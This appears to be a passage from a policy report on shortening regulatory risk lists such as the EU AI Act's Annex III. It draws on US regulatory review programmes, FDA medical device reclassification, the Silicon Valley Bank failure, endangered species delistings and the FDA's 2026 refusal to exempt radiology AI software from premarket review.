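Agencies did add rules more slowly. Dooling, at George Washington University, found that the White House reviewed 70% fewer regulatory actions in Trump's first 18 months than in Obama's. A broader count of rulemaking showed a fall of only 34% in the first year. Neither figure shows that the offset requirement caused the decline, since an administration hostile to regulation would probably have issued fewer rules anyway. If the requirement did contribute, it may have worked mainly by discouraging additions. On an AI list, discouraging additions would leave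 obsolete entries in place and could keep a dangerous new use off the list.

The official ratios also depend on what officials count. Under the guidance for the 2017 order, a new rule counted against an agency only if it was significant, while any action that saved money could count in the agency's favour. Simplifying a form could therefore offset a major rule in the tally of actions, though not in the separate budget for costs. In Britain, an independent committee checked departments' estimates, but ministers decided which measures to include, and they left out the National Living Wage, a legal minimum wage that was expensive for employers.

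Even a single rule's recorded cost can depend on how an agency classifies its financial benefits. The White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* (2025) notes that agencies sometimes record these benefits as negative costs. Suppose a fuel-economy rule adds $2,000 to the price of a car and saves its owner $2,500 in petrol. Repealing the rule saves $2,000 in costs if the agency records the petrol savings as a benefit, but adds $500 in costs if it records them as a negative cost.

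Aldy's more basic objection to offsets is that they ignore benefits. If an existing rule and a proposed one would each do more good than harm, the public is better off with both, but an offset scheme makes the agency scrap the existing rule to adopt the new one. An offset scheme for Annex III could prevent the Commission from listing a harmful system until it had removed another that might be just as harmful.

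### Which features go with real change?

The evidence on what makes a review programme work is weak, because none of these programmes was an experiment. Aldy points out that all the executive agencies took part in Obama's programme at the same time, so there is no similar group outside the programme to compare them with. Many of them were also already reviewing rules under other laws. That leaves only comparisons between agencies that differ in many ways.

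The evidence best supports planning data collection when a rule is adopted. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, found that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regularly analysed the results of its past rules, while the EPA rarely did. NHTSA officials told GAO that they planned how to evaluate a rule before issuing it. They also have an easier task, because police and hospitals already record crashes and injuries.

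The EPA's experience shows that evidence is hard to gather after a rule takes effect. When its economists tried to establish the real costs of five major rules from the 1990s and 2000s, they found insufficient public data for four and had to consult industry experts. Good data make an evaluation possible but don't guarantee that anyone will act on the results.

Expert bodies agree on this advice. ACUS's *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014) urged agencies to design new rules so that they are easier to review later. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* recommends deciding in advance what information to collect and linking each standard to the outcome it is meant to produce. Under the OECD's 2020 principles for reviewing existing rules, governments should make review a permanent part of regulation, compare actual results with the original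 aims, and spend more effort on more important rules.

The case for an outside reviewer rests more on argument than on results. Most of the experts outside government whom GAO interviewed in 2007 worried that officials were evaluating their own work. Aldy recommends that agencies consider giving reviews to officials who neither wrote nor enforce the rule. Agencies told GAO that knowledgeable outsiders are hard to find, and that even a contractor may not seem fully independent if the agency pays for the review.

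One example of review by outsiders dates from 1995, under Bill Clinton, when teams drawn from several agencies worked outside the normal chain of command to look for outdated rules. Agencies then proposed to eliminate 16,000 pages of regulations. But these were only proposals, and a page count is a poor measure of how much the rules mattered. Licensing reviews also show that outsiders can identify an unnecessary rule many times without persuading a legislature to repeal it.

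An exception among the required reviews in GAO's 2007 report suggests that support from senior officials and a route to legislators may also help. A separate law that focused on burdens required banking regulators to review their rules. They sent Congress proposals for 180 changes that only it could make, and Congress then passed a law that reduced burdens in nine areas. The regulators gave much of the credit to senior officials, who had championed the effort and freed staff for it. A reviewer of the AI Act's list might need a similar route to legislators, because the Commission doesn't have the power to make some useful changes, such as creating a lighter tier of duties.

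Deadlines with consequences force a decision, as the Texas and Australian systems show, but they don't ensure a good one. Officials who have to report progress can also lower the standard for calling a reform finished. Under George W. Bush, the White House chose 76 priority reforms from public suggestions and declared 69 of them complete by January 2009. The Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* shows that the completed items included an internal issue paper and 16 reports, at least two of which recommended no change.

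### Do reviews use up the attention they are meant to free?

Agencies' most common complaint about reviews is that they take staff from other work. All nine agencies in GAO's 2007 report named a lack of time and staff as a critical barrier, and some said reviews were the first activity they cut when money was short. Seven of the nine agencies questioned for the 2014 report also cited competing priorities. Aldy found that even drafting plans and progress reports for Obama's programme sometimes took staff away from reviews already under way.

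In 1992, George H. W. Bush paused most new regulation for 90 days to free staff to examine old rules. Several agencies said 90 days was too short for a thorough review. Broad reviews can take much longer. The Mine Safety and Health Administration spent 16 years reviewing and rewriting its ventilation standards, partly because other offices kept widening the task.

Few agencies record how much staff time and money a review takes, but OSHA did. According to GAO, a typical review took two-thirds of an analyst's time, a fifth of a lawyer's and half of another staff member's, plus $75,000 to $100,000 for contractors. If these are shares of a working year, a review took about 16 staff-months. At that rate, reviewing all 25 use cases in Annex III would take about 34 staff-years, which is a heavy load for a small office.

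Whether a review saves more time than it takes depends on how many regulators spend time on the entry it removes. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a minor entry takes up two staff-months of a regulator's time. If that is the annual figure and there is only one regulator, removing the entry would take eight years to save as much time as the review took. But Annex III applies in 27 countries. If each spent two staff-months a year on the entry, removing it would free 54 staff-months a year, and the time saved would match the time spent on the review within four months. Even if only one review in ten led to a removal, the time saved would match the time spent on all ten in about three years.

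This calculation uses an American figure from 2007 and an invented one for inspectors' time, whose true value may be close to zero. It also leaves out the harm from any mistaken removal. Still, the objection seems weaker for a short list that many authorities enforce than for a rulebook of thousands of regulations. The Commission would carry out the review, but most of the time saved would go to national authorities, so the Commission has less reason to do reviews than their total value would justify.

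Reviewing a few entries at a time would make the work more manageable. Outside experts GAO interviewed suggested that agencies examine two to five important rules thoroughly each year instead of skimming many. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which budgets for its reviews, had settled on about four a year. At that pace, the European Commission would review all of Annex III in a little over six years. It would need five to six staff-years annually if each review took as much staff time as OSHA's.

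## What happened when other regulators shortened their risk lists?

After other regulators shortened their risk lists, the results ranged from fewer reported injuries to one of the largest bank failures in American history, though people still dispute how much the shorter lists contributed to either. Most of the reviews in the previous section recorded how many rules changed but not what happened to the risk afterwards. Later outcomes were recorded in three American cases: medical devices moved to a lower class, banks released from stricter supervision when the size threshold rose, and species taken off the endangered list. These cases are not a random sample, since somebody had a reason to keep watching each one.

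### Medical devices that moved down a class

In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) recorded every device type the FDA reclassified between 1980 and 2015, and analysed the moves the agency had started itself. The FDA moved twelve types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, from class III to class II, so their makers generally no longer had to prove safety and effectiveness with clinical evidence. It moved a larger group, including ventilator tubing and hospital beds, from class II to class I. Their makers could usually sell a new model without any FDA check beforehand, which comes close to delisting.

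Rogers compared each type that moved with similar types that did not, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (moved types after − moved types before) − (comparison types after − comparison types before)

If patents on a moved type rose from 8 to 25 a year while patents on comparison types rose from 8 to 13, the estimated effect would be 17 − 5, or 12 extra patents a year. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the move. Rogers found no sign that they had diverged before it, and he checked the results against three comparison groups. The table uses his preferred group, which he matched to the moved types by their figures for the five years before the move.

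| Average per device type per year | III to II: before | III to II: estimated change | II to I: before | II to I: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | No clear change | $147 | About −27% |
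| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.4 (weak evidence) |

Far more new products appeared after device types moved from class III to class II. Patents more than doubled, and the new ones drew more citations and had about twice the stock-market value. The least experienced firms increased their submissions most. Some of the percentage increases are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Rogers reports a 600% rise in firms submitting a device to the FDA for the first time, but that is a change from one such firm per device type every 14 years to one every two years.

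Procedure prices fell only after device types moved from class II to class I. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but that figure is a change in log prices, which converts to about 27%. He used a language model to link devices to insurance claims, and could link only 15 of the device types that moved. With links made by human coders, the fall was about 13%.

Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase. This fits the results for the moves to class I but is generous for the moves to class II, after which reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year relative to all three comparison groups. The rise was statistically significant against the comparison group he prefers. It may simply reflect more people using the devices, but he could not check this because he could link only three of the twelve device types to insurance claims.

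The apparent safety gain after moves to class I also reflects a much smaller rise in reports than the comparison types had, not a fall from the old level. The types that moved averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year beforehand, yet the estimated effect is a drop of 1.77. A count can't fall below zero, so reports on the comparison types must have risen by at least 1.6 a year.

Matthew Fiedler, an economist at Brookings, suggested a possible cause in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discussed an earlier draft. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, around the time that many device types moved to class I. Reports from a period when few people filed them may be a poor guide to what would have happened under the new reporting system. Fiedler also described the safety results for moves to class II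 as noisy, with mixed signs.

Rogers instead credits legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many class II devices a defence against injury lawsuits, which they lost when their devices moved to class I. Large firms, which have more to lose in court, increased their safety-related patents most and had the biggest falls in serious events. Small firms, which can escape the largest damages through bankruptcy, improved less. He also checked device types that the FDA released in 2015, whose makers had no such defence to lose, and found no change in safety.

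The 2015 result fits both the liability explanation and Fiedler's. Those releases came long after the reporting rules had changed, so new reporting should not have caused a false improvement. The difference between large and small firms is better evidence for liability, because a general change in reporting would not obviously produce it. Rogers also found a similar fall after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, although he could make this adjustment for only the 15 linked types.

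Older device types tended to become safer after a move, relative to comparison types, while newer ones tended to become less safe. Rogers estimates that the effect changes from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years on the market for moves from class III to II, and at about 63 years for moves from II to I. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to a modest number of device types. With an alternative measure of harm, the relation with age was only marginally significant for moves from III to II and not significant for moves from II to I. The results support the idea that experience with a technology makes it safer to relax its regulation, but the age estimates are too uncertain to use as cut-offs.

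The study's biggest limit is that the FDA did not choose device types at random. It moved one large group to class I because each type scored below a cut-off based on its record of deaths and injuries. For another group, in 1998, it required that each type have no recently reported deaths, that its characteristics be well understood, and that changes to it be unlikely to create a new kind of device. The results therefore show what happens when an agency relaxes control of its safer categories, not of a typical one. Fiedler thought the findings on moves from class III to II were unlikely to apply to other class III devices.

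Earlier versions of the research made bolder claims. In a January 2023 article for ProMarket, Rogers wrote that moving devices from class III to class II had cut procedure prices by roughly 35% and attracted 1,000% more new manufacturers. The 2025 version reports no clear effect on those prices and a smaller rise in entry. In conference slides for another early version, Rogers estimated that deregulating all class II devices would be worth $132 billion, but this figure extrapolates to many device types that the FDA had judged too risky to deregulate. The basic finding on innovation has stayed the same in each revision, while the estimates for prices and safety have changed considerably.

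### Banks below a higher threshold

In 2018 Congress relaxed bank supervision by raising the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It had ordered the Federal Reserve to apply those standards to large bank holding companies after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2018 law let the Fed decide whether to apply them to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest requirements for those it thought mattered least to financial stability.

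Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology firms and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, whose value fell when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

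In April 2023, the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review gave four causes for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank's managers had failed to control its risks. Supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable it was, and they had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find. Finally, the Fed's response to the 2018 law and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

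The Federal Reserve also calculated how the bank would have fared under the old rules:

| Old requirement | Silicon Valley Bank's position |
|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress (100%) | Missed: 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Met |
| Capital that reflects paper losses on securities available for sale | Ratio falls from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the minimum |
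| Minimum capital relative to total exposure (3%) | Met |
| Annual stress tests run by supervisors | First test in 2020, instead of 2024 |

The bank would thus have broken one important rule. To comply in February 2023, it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets. Those assets alone would not have stopped the run, because customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw ten times as much, $140 billion, in two days. The old capital rule would not have helped much either, because most of the bank's paper losses were on securities it planned to hold to maturity, and that rule also left out such losses.

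The Fed acknowledged in its review that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service (2023) set out the argument that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely to catch these problems than the special standards for large banks. *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, another of its reports, notes that only one of the three large banks that failed in 2023 was subject to the special standards.

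Supervisors also failed to enforce rules that still applied. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. According to the Federal Reserve, this broke a regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors treated it as an operational matter. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors might have failed to act on a further breach too.

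However, a calculation based on the bank's actual accounts assumes that it would have behaved the same under the old rules. Earlier stress tests might have led managers to hold safer assets, and quarterly publication of a liquidity shortfall might have alarmed investors while there was still time to raise money. The Federal Reserve considered both kinds of change plausible. It also acknowledged that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid some of the toughest old rules, which would have applied only above that limit.

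Later reviews have disagreed about the threshold. Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), a law firm's commentary, finds that the Fed's inspector general did not blame the looser rules for supervisors' mistakes, except when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The exception matters because the bank was growing rapidly in those years. The threshold between the Fed's supervisory groups determined how much attention the bank got. About eight people supervised it while it was in the group for smaller regional banks, and 20 did after it moved to the group for large banks in 2021.

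In September 2026 the Fed announced the initial findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review found the 2018 law did not cause the delays in supervision. Examiners had felt it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. The same fear of blame may stop officials from removing a list entry, but here it stopped examiners from enforcing the rules. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) adds that the review attributed the collapse to losses larger than the bank's capital, deposits prone to a run, and poor preparation for emergency borrowing from the Fed.

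The Fed has not released Starling's full report, and its independence is in dispute. Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who commissioned it, had voted for the 2019 loosening. Before the findings appeared, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to her that Starling seemed closely connected to the official who designed those rules. But Fed staff wrote the April 2023 review, so it was not independent, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes it as rushed and limited in scope. The new findings are also narrower, since they concern the 2018 law's effect on examiners. Even if the law did not slow examiners down, it could have left the bank with too little liquidity.

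The higher threshold probably left the bank weaker and less closely watched than it would have been under the old rules, but nobody has shown that those rules would have saved it.

### Species that left the endangered list

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes closest to a legal list with a working exit. It protects two groups, endangered species and less imperilled "threatened" ones. A listed species brings duties for others: for example, people generally may not kill or harm an endangered animal, and federal agencies must avoid actions that would jeopardise its survival. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species. It must decide whether a species is in danger, or likely to become so, because of any of five factors:

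- damage to its habitat or range
- overuse for commercial, recreational, scientific or educational purposes
- disease or predation
- the inadequacy of existing regulatory mechanisms
- other natural or human-made factors that affect its survival

The Endangered Species Act uses the same five factors for adding and removing species, whereas Article 7 of the EU's AI Act sets different tests for additions and removals. The Fish and Wildlife Service must rely only on the best available scientific and commercial data, and cannot keep a species off the list because protecting it would be expensive. Under the fourth factor, officials must consider what would protect a species after it left the list.

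Anyone may petition for a removal, and the service must review the status of every listed species at least every five years. It has often missed that deadline, and industry groups have gone to court to force overdue reviews. If a review recommends removal, the service must still propose a rule and take public comments before the list can change.

By the end of 2023, the list had more than 1,600 American species. In the previous 50 years, about 60 had left it because they had recovered, roughly 30 because they were extinct, and some others because the original listing had relied on mistaken data or classification. Far more species have therefore been added than removed, even though the tests for both are the same. This is weak evidence of a ratchet because many species need decades to recover and some may never do so.

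After a species recovers and leaves the list, the service must work with the states to monitor it for at least five years. If the species faces a significant risk, the service must promptly use its emergency powers. These allow it to restore protection immediately for up to 240 days while it prepares an ordinary listing.

The bald eagle is the best-known success. The main cause of its decline was the pesticide DDT, which thinned its eggshells. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and took the eagle off the list in 2007, when the lower 48 states had nearly 10,000 breeding pairs. A survey in 2018 and 2019 estimated more than 70,000, although better counting methods explain part of the increase. The eagle kept much of its protection after it left the list, because other federal laws still prohibit killing eagles or disturbing their nests.

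The gray wolf has had a much rougher passage. The service has tried repeatedly to end protection for some or all wolves in the lower 48 states, and courts have repeatedly restored it:

| Protection ended | Where | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Western Great Lakes | A court restored protection in 2008 |
| 2008 | Northern Rockies | A court restored protection the same year |
| 2009 | Western Great Lakes | The service reversed the removal within months, after a lawsuit |
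| 2009 | Northern Rockies, except Wyoming | A court restored protection in 2010, and Congress ended it again in 2011 |
| 2012 | Western Great Lakes | A court restored protection in 2014 |
| 2012 | Wyoming | A court restored protection in 2014, but an appeals court reversed that in 2017 |
| 2021 | Most of the lower 48 states | A court restored protection in 2022 |

These reversals mostly concerned the service's reasoning, not a collapse in wolf numbers. In 2017, for instance, an appeals court upheld the return of protection around the Great Lakes, partly because the service had separated one healthy population from the rest of the listing without working out how this would affect the legal status of wolves elsewhere. A regulator that narrows an entry on an AI list could face a similar question about the systems that remain.

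In 2011, Congress ordered wolves in the northern Rockies removed from the endangered species list and barred courts from reviewing the decision. Wolves there survived. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service counted about 2,800 in seven western states at the end of 2022, most of them in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, although conservation groups dispute the state estimates behind such figures. The 2021 removal started worse. That February, hunters in Wisconsin killed at least 218 wolves in less than three days, although the state had allowed its licensed hunters only 119. Yearly population counts, the norm in wildlife monitoring, would have detected the losses too late to prevent them.

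### What the better outcomes had in common

The removals that went well mostly relied on evidence about the particular category. The FDA had about a decade of clinical data on daily-wear contact lenses when it moved them to class II, and it left extended-wear lenses in class III. Officials who delisted the bald eagle could count the birds and knew why their numbers had fallen. By contrast, the 2018 banking law used size to decide which banks to release from stricter rules, regardless of their deposits. Size was a poor indicator of Silicon Valley Bank's greatest weakness, which was that 94% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit and came largely from one industry.

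In the cases that turned out better, another safeguard also controlled the remaining risk. Other laws still protected eagles, and lawsuits may have encouraged large device makers to take more care. In banking, ordinary supervision was supposed to control the remaining risk, but it was too slow.

In these cases, regulators had useful information, but no one was both able and willing to intervene before the damage grew. Fed examiners knew about many of the bank's problems and did not act in time, and Wisconsin knew how many wolves it wanted hunters to spare. A judgement of low risk can also become outdated quickly. Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and within three years this bank had become a large one.

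### How far AI resembles these cases

Medical devices are the closest comparison, because the FDA, like the EU, regulates product categories and puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. But the contents of a device category change fairly slowly. A class II device must normally be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and in 1998 the FDA released only types whose modifications were unlikely to amount to something new. An entry on exam monitoring in an AI risk list has no such limit. One year it could cover a program that detects a second face on camera, and the next year an AI agent that judges a student's behaviour.

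Age is therefore a less useful guide for AI than for devices. Lenders have used statistical credit scores since the 1950s, long enough to pass even Rogers's 63-year mark, but a model trained last month to predict defaults may fail in ways that nobody saw in the older scores. The relevant measure is how long people have used the current technique for that purpose, which for most AI is a few years at most.

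Liability would also be a weaker substitute. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make it easier to sue over defective software, but they mainly cover death, injury, property damage and data loss. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and may never learn that the tool was at fault. The gains from removal may be smaller too, because device makers escaped an outside check that could cost tens of millions of dollars, while most providers under Annex III assess their own systems.

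Banks, like AI products, can grow quickly. A bank can triple in size in two years, and an AI product can spread even faster. The 2018 change is also the nearest precedent for raising the EU's compute threshold, since both thresholds use size as a proxy for danger. The comparison is weaker for most Annex III entries, because a faulty recruitment tool does not cause other recruitment tools to fail, as a bank run can with other banks. But many employers may buy the same tool, and its mistakes would then affect all their applicants at once.

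Species change far more slowly than AI systems. Five years of monitoring is short in the life of a long-lived bird, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Officials can also count animals, while nobody yet counts the systems covered by Annex III. The wolf litigation depended on American courts that readily hear conservation groups. Campaigners have much less access to the EU's courts, so a mistaken removal from Annex III would probably last until the Commission or legislators chose to correct it.

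## Why did the FDA refuse to exempt radiology AI from premarket review?

The FDA refused because it did not accept that a company's record with earlier products, combined with monitoring after sale, could replace its own check of each new product. The software helps radiologists read scans and belongs to class II, so each new product normally needs a 510(k) clearance before its maker can sell it. An exemption would have ended that check but left the other class II duties in place. The US government has considered an exemption twice, first in a sweeping 2021 proposal and then in 2026 in response to a much more careful petition.

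### The 2021 proposal

On 15 January 2021, five days before the end of Donald Trump's first term, the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed to permanently exempt 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from premarket review. The FDA had temporarily relaxed its rules for these products during the pandemic. In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, HHS treated the relaxation as a chance to compare the devices' safety with and without premarket review. It counted the reports for each device type from November 2010 to November 2020 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events.

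The list included all six of the radiology AI product codes, the FDA's labels for narrow device types, that the later petition would cover. Five had no reports, and the sixth had one, for a malfunction. HHS concluded that premarket review was no longer necessary to ensure that these devices were safe and effective. It also cited estimates that preparing a 510(k), the premarket submission, costs between $100,000 and $4 million.

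The lack of reports over ten years was weak evidence because the FDA had created most of these categories only in 2017 and 2018. The comparison with the pandemic was also weak. The relaxed rules had applied for only about eight months when the search ended, and some of them just let makers modify devices the FDA had already cleared.

Three radiology societies objected in a joint letter in March 2021. They complained that HHS had proposed no replacement for the 510(k) to ensure that exempted software worked safely after hospitals installed it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Groups Push HHS to Reject Proposal for Permanent De-Regulation*. Howard Fleishon of the American College of Radiology did not expect the new administration to adopt the plan, but wanted experts to explain the danger "in case the proposal resurfaces".

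The new administration withdrew the proposal on 16 April. HHS and FDA (2021) found that the department had relied solely on the count of adverse events. That count can't show the rate of harm, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. It also shows little about effectiveness, which the law requires the FDA to consider. For example, a monitor that gives a wrong reading can lead a surgeon to a bad decision without anyone reporting the monitor.

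HHS had also used the count badly. It proposed to exempt 50 device types because they had no reports of deaths, ignoring reports of injuries and malfunctions. One type had 73 reports, including 52 about injuries, and HHS had described it incorrectly. The list also included a type of home ventilator. HHS and FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted or notified the FDA about the proposal.

### A narrower request

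Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads chest X-rays and brain scans, revived the idea on 22 October 2025 through a consultancy, Rubrum Advising. Its petition covered four device types. A maker could skip the 510(k) for a new product only if it already held a relevant clearance:

| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (medical image analyser) | Marks places on a scan that may be abnormal | Any detection or diagnosis type |
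| Diagnosis | Assesses a finding, for instance by scoring how suspicious it looks | Any detection or diagnosis type |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | Any detection or diagnosis type |
| Triage and notification | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent | Triage only |

The petition also addressed the radiologists' 2021 complaint by proposing requirements to replace premarket review. Makers would have to monitor how their products performed after sale, let users export the AI's results, and supply the software only to sites that trained their staff to use it. The existing rules on design, labelling and quality management would still apply, and any maker could still choose premarket review.

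Harrison.ai argued that the FDA's process was keeping useful software from American patients. Companies typically sought clearance for a few narrow tasks in the United States while selling much broader products elsewhere. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company describes systems that look for more than 100 findings at once and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. With an exemption, makers could choose their own tests, such as a single study that covered many findings. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the petition explicitly built on the first Trump administration's proposal.

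### When silence means yes

Section 510(m)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA exempt a class II device type if a 510(k) "is not necessary to assure the safety and effectiveness of the device". The agency can act on its own initiative or on a petition from any interested person. It must publish a notice, take comments for 60 days, and publish its decision within 120 days of the notice. If the FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving a petition, the petition counts as granted.

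These time limits do not fit together well because they start on different dates. The FDA (2025) published its notice on 29 December, 68 days after the petition's date of 22 October. The 120 days, counted from the notice, would have ended on 28 April 2026, but the 180 days, counted from the petition's date, ended on 20 April. An official who worked to the later date could have accidentally let the exemption take effect. The FDA replied on 1 April, 19 days before the earlier deadline.

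Most of the review programmes described earlier leave a rule in place if nobody acts. In this case, the rule would have lapsed if the FDA had done nothing, which gave the agency a strong reason to answer quickly. But it had only 52 days between the end of the comment period and the deadline, and if it had missed the deadline, companies could have sold new diagnostic software without FDA review.

The agency generally considers four factors when it decides on an exemption:

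- The device type has no significant history of misleading claims or of risks from its inherent characteristics.
- The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
- Users would readily detect a change that affected safety or effectiveness before it caused harm, or such a change would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
- Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

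A clean record satisfies only part of this test. The other factors concern how well people understand the technology and whether they would notice if a new version were worse. The 2021 proposal did not address them.

### Who wanted the exemption

Harrison.ai counted 48 comments on the petition, and most opposed it. The petition's clearest supporters were other companies that sell radiology AI. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes one of them, Lunit, which argued that repeating premarket review for each minor update or new type of lesion adds less and less safety while raising costs and delaying access. That argument is reasonable for small changes by an experienced maker, but the exemption would also have covered entirely new products, as the Radiological Society of North America pointed out. Another vendor, Quibim, supported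 the petition on condition that the FDA also required more transparency and trained users.

The exemption would have reduced the cost of regulation for firms already in the market and kept it as a barrier to others. Lunit praised the proposal for keeping out "unproven manufacturers". Harrison.ai now has nine FDA clearances. A start-up with none would still have had to take its first product through the full process, while established competitors launched theirs without waiting. The companies best placed to ask for relief will naturally propose conditions they already meet. That doesn't make the petition wrong, since a firm with experience may well need less checking.

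Vendors disagreed about the petition. RevealDx, which received its own clearance in February 2026, asked the FDA to reject it entirely and was especially worried about diagnosis software. The company may have wanted competitors to pay for clearance as it just had, or it may have thought the software too risky.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor opposed the petition, but proposed ten changes in case the FDA granted it. Its strongest objection was that a company could get a simple tool cleared through the ordinary process just to qualify for the exemption, then sell something far more complex without review. The college therefore wanted the earlier clearance to cover the same type of device, similar technology and a related clinical use. Under that condition, clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays would not let a maker skip review of software that reads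 three-dimensional chest scans.

The American College of Radiology also noted that an exempted product would have no FDA summary. The agency publishes one for each device it clears, and these summaries are the public's main source of information about how such software performs. The college proposed public summaries of each product and its monitoring results, along with compulsory participation in an independent national registry. It also asked the FDA to be ready to reverse the exemption quickly. Its members worried that hospitals would have to do more of the checking themselves, which nobody pays them to do.

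Opponents doubted that any such conditions would be enough. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) said that radiology AI can fail silently. Unlike a broken pump, which stops, software that overlooks a tumour produces a result that looks normal. The society added that the performance of a model trained on mammograms may not help predict how well the same company's lung software will work, because the patients, images and typical errors differ.

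The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) based its strongest argument on an older generation of detection software for mammograms. American clinics widely adopted the software before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. A large later study found that it did not improve cancer detection, and some radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. The centre also criticized the FDA's four factors, arguing that nobody can be sure a device type has no history of problems, because much reporting of adverse events is voluntary and good studies after sale are scarce.

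This evidence supports caution, but it also suggests that premarket review works less well than the centre's conclusion implies. The older mammography software had been through FDA review too. The centre also cites research showing that many FDA-cleared AI devices lack robust testing outside the places where they were developed. If so, review misses a good deal, and removing it would lose less protection than its defenders imply. The centre would reply that weak review needs strengthening, and that it is still the only point at which someone independent must look at the evidence before a device is used on patients.

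### The grounds for refusal

The FDA gave its reasons in a 16-page letter, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Much of the letter concerned the petition's central condition, the earlier clearance. A clearance means that one product was substantially equivalent to another. In the agency's view, it "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the processes behind that product, let alone those needed for the next one. A new use can require different medical expertise, patient data and methods for establishing the correct answers used to test the software.

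The FDA supported this with figures from its own files. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared under one product code. In each case, the reasons included problems with the maker's performance testing or its results, and many of these makers already had an authorisation for similar software. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because it bears directly on the claim that experienced companies don't need premarket review, although it covers only one product code.

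The agency also objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. A detection tool has to find something on a scan that nobody has pointed out, while a diagnosis tool may start from a spot the radiologist has already marked and estimate how suspicious it is. Good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on the other, and makers need different methods to test each kind of tool.

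The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice a change in the software by looking at the images themselves or through routine testing. Ready detection is one way to satisfy the third factor. The FDA replied that often nobody knows a patient's true condition until the software's error has already contributed to a wrong diagnosis. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may be unable to tell without a biopsy whether the mark is a false alarm.

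One radiologist would find it hard to notice a decline in the software's accuracy. Suppose she reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 25 of the women have cancer. Software that marks 90% of cancers would mark 22 or 23 on average, and a version that marks 80% would mark 20. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three from one year to the next. Across 100,000 mammograms with 500 cancers, the worse version would miss 50 more on average. Somebody could detect that difference, but only by combining results from many clinics and following patients until their diagnoses were clear.

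Radiologists also have little reason to report the errors they do notice. The American College of Radiology explained that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes her own conclusion in the patient's report, so MAUDE would have no record of the disagreement. This is the most likely reason the 2021 search found almost nothing. It also limits what we can learn about radiology AI from Rogers's study of reclassified devices. He found no rise in reported harm after the FDA relaxed control of products such as hospital beds, whose failures are much easier to see.

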